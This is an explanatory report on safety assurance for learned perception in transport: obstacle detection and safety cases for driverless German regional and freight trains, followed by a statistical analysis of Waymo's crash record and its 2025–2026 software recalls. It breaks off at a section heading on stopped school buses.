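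At 600 metres, a person half a metre wide covers about three pixels of a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over 60 degrees. A telephoto lens with a 10-degree view increases that to 19 pixels, but the track leaves its view sooner in a curve. The system must also determine whether the person is on the train's own track or safely beside it, so safe.trAIn used a separate network to find the track in the image.

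### How often the detector may miss

EU rules give developers three ways to justify the risk they accept: follow a recognised code of practice, match a comparable system already in service, or estimate the risk explicitly. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) finds problems with all three. No code of practice exists for safety-critical learned components, and metros are not comparable because their tracks are protected. Explicit estimates for individual driving functions range from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3.

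Human drivers are the obvious benchmark, but there is no settled figure for their performance. Simply assuming one human error per 1,000 hours gives a demanding target. However, Thomas and Conrad cite an accident study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they had little chance to see the obstacle and react in time.

The safe.trAIn team aimed for a system "overall as good as driver", according to *safe.trAIn*, a keynote by a Siemens engineer (Zeller, 2025). Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so the team set a probability of failure on demand instead of an hourly failure rate. The detector may miss 1% of the obstacles present, so its recall, the share of real obstacles it detects, has to be 99%. Recall is a different measure from the drivers' 30%. A system can detect nearly every obstacle and still avoid few collisions if most people step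 onto the track just ahead of the train.

A target miss rate of 1% is feasible to test. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent obstacle scenes without a miss would support it at 95% confidence. But real scenes that represent what the train will meet are scarce, so developers use simulated images, which they have to justify separately.

### What the railway standards require

Three European standards govern most of this work. EN 50126 describes the life cycle of a railway system from concept to decommissioning, EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling systems, and EN 50716 covers software. Röhrig found that the rules for the train as a whole still apply when some of its parts use machine learning. But EN 50716 lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "NR", not recommended, for every safety integrity level from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

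A developer may still depart from the standard by justifying the choice for the specific application, and can borrow methods from other documents, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. But no existing package of measures corresponds to a particular SIL, so the developer must prove for each system that the chosen measures are effective enough. Many other requirements of EN 50716 would also remain unmet because they call for activities and documents that suit only conventional programs.

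The safety case must contain this justification. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim the developers want to establish. A parallelogram below it states the strategy for dividing that goal into smaller ones. Engineers keep dividing goals until each is narrow enough to be supported directly by evidence, such as a test result or document, which they show in a circle. Other symbols hold assumptions and context, such as the ODD. A reviewer can follow the lines up from any test result to see which goals it is meant to support, and can also spot goals that have no evidence beneath them.

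### The method of safe.trAIn

Siemens led the project, which started in January 2022 with 17 partners and a budget of about 23 million euros. It was due to end in December 2024, but the partners extended it to March 2025 because missing test data had delayed the work. Meller and colleagues describe the aim as showing how a safety case would work, mostly in a simulated test environment, because test runs in regular railway traffic are difficult to arrange. The partners did not attempt a complete safety case.

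The system combined cameras, lidar, satellite positioning and a map. Learned detectors looked for people, large objects and the track, and a conventional detector searched the lidar data separately. The safety argument had five parts: the development process, redundancy in the design, an understanding of why the system produces its outputs, testing, and run-time monitors.

To organise the first part, the team listed 22 "AI safety concerns", which are problems specific to learned components that could make a system less safe. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe the procedure:

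1. Choose the concerns that apply to the system, and add any that the published lists lack.
2. Break each concern into goals that fit the application. "Lack of robustness", for example, becomes a list of conditions such as fog or dust on the lens.
3. Give each goal a verifiable requirement that is either met or not. This is often a threshold for a measured value, but it can also be a review by independent experts.
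4. Collect the evidence during development. If a requirement is not met, correct the component and measure again.

The evidence for the safety case comes from different stages. During data collection, the team checks labels and looks for underrepresented situations. During training, it measures accuracy and robustness and checks whether the network has merely memorised its examples. Later, the team runs the component on the train's own computer to check that it responds quickly enough. In field tests, the component first runs in shadow mode, processing live images without controlling the train. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, wanted to automate as many of these steps as possible, because each retrained network needs new evidence.

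Some of the checks examine what influences a network's answers as well as the answers themselves. In one, the team measured how strongly the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" influenced the answer "obstacle". The two scores were identical, which Zeller took as a sign that the network was responding to the concepts' shared context. The network that recognised bears by the snow had the same weakness.

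### A small safety case for the track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues work through three of the concerns for the track detector, a neural network that marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. They measure its accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track, divided by the number that either or both mark as track. If the label marks 10,000 pixels as track and the network marks 9,500, with 9,000 in common, the IoU is 9,000/10,500, or about 0.86.

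The published example leaves its thresholds as symbols. The numbers in this version are illustrative.

| Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Inaccurate labels** | | |
| The labelling process is sound | Work follows a quality guideline, and labellers pass a test on it | Guideline, test results |
| Developers know the effect of wrong labels | Inspectors review more than 10% of labels; training on deliberately corrupted labels changes the mean IoU by at most 0.02 | Inspection report, comparison of two trained networks |
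| Software finds suspicious labels | People correct or remove every image below a label-quality score | Output of the checking program |
| **Synthetic data** | | |
| Accuracy is similar on real and synthetic images | Mean IoU differs by at most 0.02 | Test on both sets |
| The network processes both similarly | Distributions of its internal values differ by less than a set limit | Comparison of neuron activity |
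| **Lack of robustness** | | |
| Deliberate attacks can be left out | Experts approve a written argument | Risk analysis |
| The network copes with difficult conditions in the ODD | Mean IoU is at least 0.85 in each condition | Tests with altered images |
| No unknown weakness remains | Mean IoU is at least 0.85 on images from a search for unlisted problems | Results of the search |

Suppose the network scores 0.91 on real images, 0.92 on synthetic ones and 0.82 in fog. It meets the synthetic-data requirement but not the robustness requirement. The developers can retrain it with more foggy images, or remove dense fog from the ODD and require the train to slow down or stop in it. If they retrain, they have to repeat the other tests.

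The structure makes gaps easy to find, including one that affects several goals. Real images of difficult conditions are scarce, so the developers simulate fog by altering real photographs. This test supports the robustness goal only if the altered images affect the network as real fog would. The safety case addresses that question under "synthetic data", so a weak answer there also weakens the evidence for robustness.

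The safety case needs a suitable measure as well as a threshold, because a network can score a high IoU while missing distant track. On straight, level track, the rails appear as a triangle that narrows towards the horizon, and the area beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance. If the image shows the track from 10 metres onwards, the part beyond 300 metres makes up only (10/300)², or 0.11%, of the track pixels. A network that missed only this part would still score an IoU of 0.999. Under the earlier assumptions, a train that can detect track only up to 300 metres ahead has to stay below about 85 km/h. The safety case would therefore need a separate requirement for distant track.

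Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim that their example requirements are sufficient. They acknowledge that dividing a broad concern into smaller goals can lose part of it, and that the method does not estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. The method shows that the developers have dealt with known problems in an orderly way. The link to the 1% target has to come from tests of the whole system.

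### What the project could not demonstrate

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, name methods or documents for 17 of the 22 concerns and dismiss one as irrelevant. They list the remaining four as concerns that the project could not show were mitigated.

The first is the gap between synthetic and real data. The project had a theoretical argument for handling the gap, and researchers have published ways to measure it. But Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that convincingly showed that no gap existed, and safe.trAIn did not show this either. This is probably the most damaging admission, because much of the testing relied on simulation.

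The project also could not show that the obstacle detector works in corner cases, meaning rare or extreme situations within the ODD. To do so, developers would first need a method for finding these cases, and then a reliable way to detect scenes unlike the training data. The team tried one such method, which correctly flagged a shopping cart and a signal box as unfamiliar, but two examples do not show how often it would miss something.

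Developers would have to show that they had dealt with the sources of uncertainty, such as noisy images and gaps in the training data, and that a monitor could track uncertainty in operation. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project did not address this topic. Zeller's keynote describes some uncertainty estimates as partially implemented in the design, so the system may have had a way to estimate uncertainty without evidence that it worked.

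The fourth is data drift, a gradual change in what the cameras see. A monitor would have to detect in real time that conditions had changed or that accuracy was falling. Methods for this exist, but the project had not applied them to the train. The team dismissed the concern about concept drift, in which the meaning of the categories changes, reasoning that a human "will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train".

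TÜV NORD, one of the testing organisations in the consortium, assessed the system and concluded that it did not meet the functional requirements, especially the 600-metre range. It also found the evidence less mature than is usual for conventional software. TÜV NORD considered the approach suitable in principle, but wanted it applied more completely and thoroughly in many places, above all in proving that the measures had the claimed effect. The project had also not examined whether its training tools were fit for safety work. Checking these tools matters more than checking ordinary programming tools, because the training software produces the component's behaviour and a fault in it is harder to notice in the result.

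### Redundancy and shared causes

A single camera network is unlikely to meet a strict target, so designers combine several channels, each with its own sensor or software. Suppose that two channels each miss 1% of obstacles and that the train brakes if either reports one. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a dark coat against a dark background. These shared misses make up 0.05 × 1% = 0.05% of cases. The other 0.95% still coincide by chance, which adds 0.0095², or about 0.009%. The total is about 0.06%, six times the independent figure.

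| Share of misses with a common cause | Two channels both miss | Three channels all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |

A third detection channel cuts the combined miss rate a hundredfold if the channels miss obstacles independently, but it hardly helps if 5% of their misses are shared. Removing the common causes of those misses then helps more than adding channels.

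Choosing a voting rule also means trading missed obstacles against needless stops. If any one channel can stop the train, each added channel adds its own false alarms. Three channels that each raise one false alarm in 300 hours would together stop the train needlessly about once in 100 hours. A majority vote suppresses most of these false alarms, but it misses an obstacle whenever at least two of the three channels miss it. If each channel misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are fully independent, the vote misses about 0.03%. Thomas and Conrad include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals, so designers cannot simply choose the most sensitive arrangement.

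### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated how reliable redundancy could make obstacle detection on GoA 4 freight trains at speeds up to 120 km/h. They set the tolerable rate of missed obstacles at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

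Their design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A voter in the module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and signals a fault if the two disagree for long. A second voter brakes the train as soon as the three modules stop agreeing. The train therefore fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or a voter fails.

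The researchers modelled a module as a Markov chain and analysed it with PRISM, the program that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for TaxiNet. Voter and sensor faults turned out to matter little, so a short calculation reproduces the result. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, one module misses 0.04², or 0.0016. Obstacles or degraded images occur twice in 24 hours, by assumption. The hazard rate is then

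(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

almost 300 times below the limit. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and fail the target by a wide margin. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which does not match its own inputs.) Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system is already certifiable with cameras alone.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, all six channels together may miss no more than 1.2 obstacles in a million. Since each channel misses 4% of obstacles, at most about one in 33,000 of its misses may come from a cause that affects all six. If 5% of misses had such a cause, as in the earlier example, the hazard rate would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 1,700 times the limit.

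The calculation also shows that the proposed targets are far apart. If a train meets two obstacles a day, safe.trAIn's 1% target would allow a miss about every 1,200 hours, a rate over 8,000 times the freight limit. The two targets are equivalent only if a train meets an obstacle once in 100,000 hours. Developers therefore need data on how often obstacles occur before they can decide how good the detector must be.

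Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge an obstacle in the standards. Under EN 50129, redundancy counts as protection against random hardware faults, but a trained network's errors are systematic. They therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for imperfect learning.

### Testing whether channels fail independently

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test to compare the two channels of a module. An algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

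Such a test can reveal that two channels rely on the same features, but it does not establish that their errors are independent. One channel might rely on a person's head and the other on the legs, and both could fail when the person lies on the track. A test that finds no association may also have used too few images to detect a weak one. In the freight calculation, even a very weak association would invalidate the argument.

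Some scenes are simply harder than others, and this alone links the errors of separately built channels. Suppose that 10% of obstacles are hard to see and each channel misses 9.1% of these, but only 0.1% of the rest. Each channel still misses 1% overall. Even if the channels err independently within each group, they both miss

0.1 × 0.091² + 0.9 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0008,

or about 0.08% of obstacles, eight times the figure for full independence. Training the second network on different photographs would not change this if distant people in dark clothes remain difficult for both.

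The most direct check is to count joint misses. In 30,000 obstacle scenes, two channels that each miss 1% would both miss about three scenes if they were independent, and about 18 if 5% of their misses had a common cause. A test of that size can expose strong dependence. But developers would need about 2.5 million obstacle scenes in which at least one of the six channels detected the obstacle to support the freight limit by counting alone. The scenes would also have to include the rare conditions that cause joint failures.

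Engineers have reason to expect fewer shared errors from channels that use different physical principles and processing methods. A lidar measures an object's shape regardless of its colour in the camera image, and a conventional program is not affected by gaps in the training data. The safe.trAIn project combined different sensors and methods for this reason. Engineers still have to examine each remaining common cause of failure, such as fog, a faulty map or a mistake in the software that merges the results.

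Safeguards can also interfere with one another. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach et al., 2024) describes a simulation of a train in a shunting yard whose camera network had to recognise signals. One safeguard used a map of signal positions and stopped the train if the network detected no signal where there should be one. The other used conventional image processing to reject doubtful detections. With the map alone, 82.8% of 500 runs were safe, but this fell to 63.0% when both safeguards were used.

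The image checker had removed every false detection in the test, but it also rejected correct ones. In some runs, the train detected a proceed signal, which then changed back to stop. When the checker rejected the detection of the stop signal, the map safeguard no longer applied, and the train could pass the signal. With neither safeguard, all 500 runs were safe because the network kept detecting stop signals that were not there and the train hardly moved. Gruteser and colleagues therefore measured the distance travelled.

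### The AutomatedTrain demonstration

A later German project, AutomatedTrain, put driverless operation on real track. It brought together Siemens Mobility, the railway company Deutsche Bahn and other partners, and had about 42.6 million euros of federal funding when Siemens announced it. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Deutsche Bahn's digitalisation programme, the plan was to equip two regional trains of different series and test how they react to an obstacle on the track.

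In September 2026, Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reported that a Siemens Mireo train had travelled from the depot to its starting station without a driver. After receiving a command to start, the train prepared itself for service and ran its self-tests. It detected and reacted to obstacles on the way. Automatic train operation drove the train under the European signalling system ETCS, while sensors, a digital map and precise positioning provided information about the track.

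The AVVO (Advanced Vital Vehicle Operation) platform connected these systems. It controlled the train's preparation, direction of travel and brakes, monitored its movement, and provided a secure link to the control centre. It was also designed to bring the train to a safe state after a malfunction. But the detector could miss a person without malfunctioning, and the platform would then brake only if another channel or a monitor detected the error.

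The demonstration shows that the parts work together on an open network, something safe.trAIn had tested mainly in simulation. But approval requires evidence of how often they fail. To support even the 1% target, the train would have to encounter about 300 independent, representative obstacles without missing one, and the report gives neither the number of obstacles nor the number of runs. A trip from a depot is also easier than regular service, because no passengers are on board yet and the train usually runs slowly. At 40 km/h, the train from the earlier example stops within 73 metres, about an eighth of the distance it needs at 120 km/h.

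The partners describe the project as groundwork for standards and later approval. As part of that groundwork, safe.trAIn produced two specifications with the German standards body. One is a common vocabulary for describing the ODD of an automated train, and DIN's *safe train* mentions plans to present both to the European committee for railway electronics. A shared vocabulary would let an assessor compare the conditions in which a train was tested with those in which it is meant to run. It would not change the "not recommended" in EN 50716, so for now a developer who wants to carry passengers at GoA 4 on an open line has to justify every learned component individually.

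## Waymo's crash record: what fleet statistics can show

The German train projects did not establish how often their systems would fail in regular service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, can approach that question with data from more than a quarter of a billion miles. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The cars' software can request guidance from remote staff in confusing situations. Waymo's crash record is the largest body of service data on a learned system in transport. It covers the whole closed loop of sensors, software, vehicle and traffic, so researchers don't have to estimate how errors in single images lead to harm.

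### How the comparison works

The method compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo applies it to newer data on its Safety Impact hub web page.

Waymo supplies the mileage and counts only miles without a human driver. The crashes come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which has required them since 2021. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Because so many crashes are this minor, the researchers focus on three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment,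 and a serious or fatal injury. They classify each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who caused the crash. They exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if the Waymo may have contributed, because police data do not list untouched vehicles either.

The human benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of the miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a county, the researchers weight each area's human crash rate by Waymo's share of miles there. For example, suppose that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a dense city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that had the same crash rates in each area, but drove 70% of its miles in the centre, would average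 4.8 and look about 70% worse without the weighting.

Kusano and colleagues found statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes over the 56.7 million miles through January 2025. The reduction in serious or fatal injuries was 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Collisions between vehicles at intersections had the largest reduction in number. Those with injuries were 96% less frequent than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76 to 98%). None of the 11 crash types showed a significant increase.

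### Three serious crashes instead of 58

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The hub lists both the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, and dividing the second by the first gives the number expected from human drivers. For serious crashes, it lists 55 fewer, a reduction of 94.82%, so the expected number is 55/0.9482, or 58, and Waymo had 3.

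| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance can strongly affect a count as small as three. If the true average over this distance were 8.8 crashes, a fleet would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.6, the fleet would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or 85% to 99% below the benchmark. Errors in the benchmark alone could explain the result only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

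Figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. The hub shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the previous edition of the data, in which the expected number was 1.2 and the chance of having none was 30%.

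The total of three may rise, because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after a police report confirms the severity. The total has not changed since Waymo's December 2025 edition, when the expected number was 38. In June 2026, an SUV hit a stopped Waymo from behind in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The hub's numbers imply only one serious crash in the Phoenix area, where a motorcyclist died in September 2025, so the total probably does not yet include the Scottsdale crash. Even if the true number were six, the reduction would be 90%.

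### Deaths need far more miles

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The rate for US traffic as a whole is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or more exactly 1.09. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a fleet without any deaths needs, by the 3/*n* rule,

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

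At about four million miles a week, Waymo passed that distance in early July 2026. If nobody had died in its crashes, it could now claim a death rate no worse than the national one.

However, at least two people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025 in San Francisco, a speeding Tesla hit an empty Waymo that had stopped legally, according to Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such cases. SegmentFault describes a six-car pile-up at a red light that killed one person and injured five. A motorcyclist died in Tempe, near Phoenix, on 14 September 2025. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes an empty Waymo slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian. The motorcycle ran into its rear left corner, the rider fell into the road, and a passing car hit him. That car's driver fled, and police were searching for them, Boing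 Boing (2025) reported.

Each death raises the upper bound after *n* miles and therefore the distance needed:

| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show less than 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show less than 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 275 million | 135 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 580 million | 285 million |
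| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 710 million | 350 million |

With two deaths, the distance needed to demonstrate the national rate more than doubles, to about 580 million miles. But the national rate is an imperfect benchmark because it measures people killed per mile driven by all vehicles, whereas Waymo counts fatal crashes involving one of its vehicles. If two cars collide and one person dies, that adds one death to the national count, but both drivers were involved in a fatal crash. The rate at which drivers are involved in fatal crashes is therefore higher than the death rate.

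*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides the numbers for a better benchmark. In the metropolitan areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, police recorded 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, the value in the last column. At this rate, human drivers would have been in six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. This suggests, but does not prove, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over the same distance. The benchmark also covers whole metropolitan areas, including fast roads that Waymo may have used less.

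In both fatal crashes, other vehicles ran into cars that had stopped or were slowing down. If Waymo's record leaves out these deaths, a fair comparison would also have to leave out drivers whom others hit from the human benchmark. If those drivers made up half of the 4,895, the benchmark would fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles, and Waymo would again need about 270 million miles without a death that its cars had caused.

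Waymo has also used simulation to try to estimate its effect on traffic deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause, because they only test it on crashes that people have had.

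### Who counts the crashes

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that its method has passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Anyone who does so still has to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and mostly on its accounts of its own crashes.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. To correct for this, Waymo divides the police count of human drivers' injury crashes by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark would be 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit its cities. It does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, so if human crashes are missing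 from those counts, its advantage is larger than the published figures.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. They started with 1,692 records from all companies and eliminated duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off, which left 736 crashes. They then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

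These 64 crashes in 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60 to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin the total crash rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that result is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

In San Francisco, Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. IIHS found 76% fewer injury crashes there, while the hub shows 90% fewer. The human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and the hub's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than a third of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole metropolitan area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards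 the busy streets where its cars drive. The hub's comparison is closer to the conditions the cars face, but it also makes them look safer.

Rear-end crashes offer a rough check on such distortions. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. A car has limited influence over whether it is hit from behind, so part of the 40% may come from differences in roads or reporting. Even if all of it did, correcting for those differences would still leave an 85% reduction in crashes where the Waymo hits the car ahead. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two such crashes.

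Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human-driven cars, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 88% and 92% at 25.3 million miles. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, against recent human-driven cars with modern assistance systems. Claims depend on who is liable, so they give less weight to crashes that other drivers caused. But Waymo took part in both studies, so they do not meet the demand for independent evaluation.

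Outside reviewers of the crash reports also rarely blame the software. Understanding AI, a newsletter, examined 45 of the most serious crashes from several months of 2025. The one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage, so it can include companies that do not publish their miles. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in crashes at intersections, but a mix of types cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. IIHS president David Harkey considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

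### Selected roads, changing software and rare situations

Waymo's cars drive on streets that the company has mapped in advance, in cities with hardly any snow. The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate result. Excluding freeways from both sides is fair, but the 95% figure does not measure how the cars would do on freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' crashes in the IIHS data.

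Matching by place still leaves some differences on the remaining roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with about 8% of the human crashes. This may mean that Waymo drives more on slow streets, where crashes do less harm. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, and driving late at night is riskier. Researchers can't correct for either difference because nobody publishes the necessary mileage by speed limit or hour.

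Another difference is that about half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody on board, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars cannot explain most of the benefit.

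Waymo's software changes as the miles accumulate, which weakens any claim about the current version. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool data across versions, and even manufacturers, when they evaluate a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Much of the mileage is also recent. The fleet drove 37% of it, or 100 million miles, in the first half of 2026. Human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo recorded none. However, 100 million miles are too few to show that Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Even with no deaths, they would show only that the rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, and the human rate is 2.2.

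A bad release could also go unnoticed. In two weeks, the fleet drives about eight million miles, over which human drivers would have 1.7 serious crashes on average. If a faulty version made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, there would be an 18% chance of no serious crash in those two weeks. Waymo therefore tests each version before release and does not rely on crash statistics to approve it.

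The average also combines situations that the cars handle very differently. They had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Seven injury crashes involved pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes with pedestrians overall, but seven crashes are far too few to show whether the cars are equally safe around a child near a school and an adult at a crossing.

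### Safer than human drivers

Waymo's statistics support the claim that, on the streets it serves, its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. Teoh and colleagues note that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a system safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. If sober and attentive drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had 29 over the same distance, and Waymo's rate would be 90% lower than theirs. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a benchmark when it tests collision avoidance, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

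Fewer crashes per mile also do not guarantee fewer injuries overall. Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injuries assumes that each driverless mile replaced one human-driven mile. If it took 1.5 robotaxi miles, including empty trips, to replace one human-driven mile, injury crashes would still fall by 73%. The benefit would disappear at about 5.6 robotaxi miles per human-driven mile. But if cheap robotaxis led people to make extra trips, those miles would only add crashes.

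Before release, Waymo argues in a safety case that its cars are safe enough, using acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation. It does not base this argument on the crash statistics, which serve afterwards as a check on whether the process worked.

The record cannot simply be converted into an integrity level either. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, 271 million miles take about 18 million hours, so three serious crashes give a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, compared with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ for human drivers. But an integrity level limits dangerous failures of the system, while Waymo's count includes crashes that other people caused and leaves out failures that hurt nobody.

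Crash rates leave out errors that don't cause a crash, so a low rate is not evidence of error-free operation. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus whose stop arms were still extended, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash, so the crash rate does not include this error.

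## Waymo's recalls: repeated errors in a fleet with few serious crashes

An error that causes no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus, can still lead to a recall. US law requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA and the public of a safety defect even if they have already corrected it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. A software recall rarely takes cars off the road. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates the cars wirelessly.

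Waymo filed the following five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The vehicle numbers include every car that ran the software, whether or not it made the error.

| Filed | Faulty behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still showed its stop signals | 3,067 | Software update, November 2025 | More violations; NHTSA is investigating the remedy |
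| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending at filing | Another car entered a flooded street |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway work zones at speed | 3,871 | Software update, June 2026 | 11 further incidents in closed lanes |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and continued in them | 4,488 | No freeway driving; software remedy pending | Still off freeways on 30 November |
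| November 2026 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer who had stopped it | 4,488 | Software update, completed 6 November | Too early to tell |

### Stopped school buses

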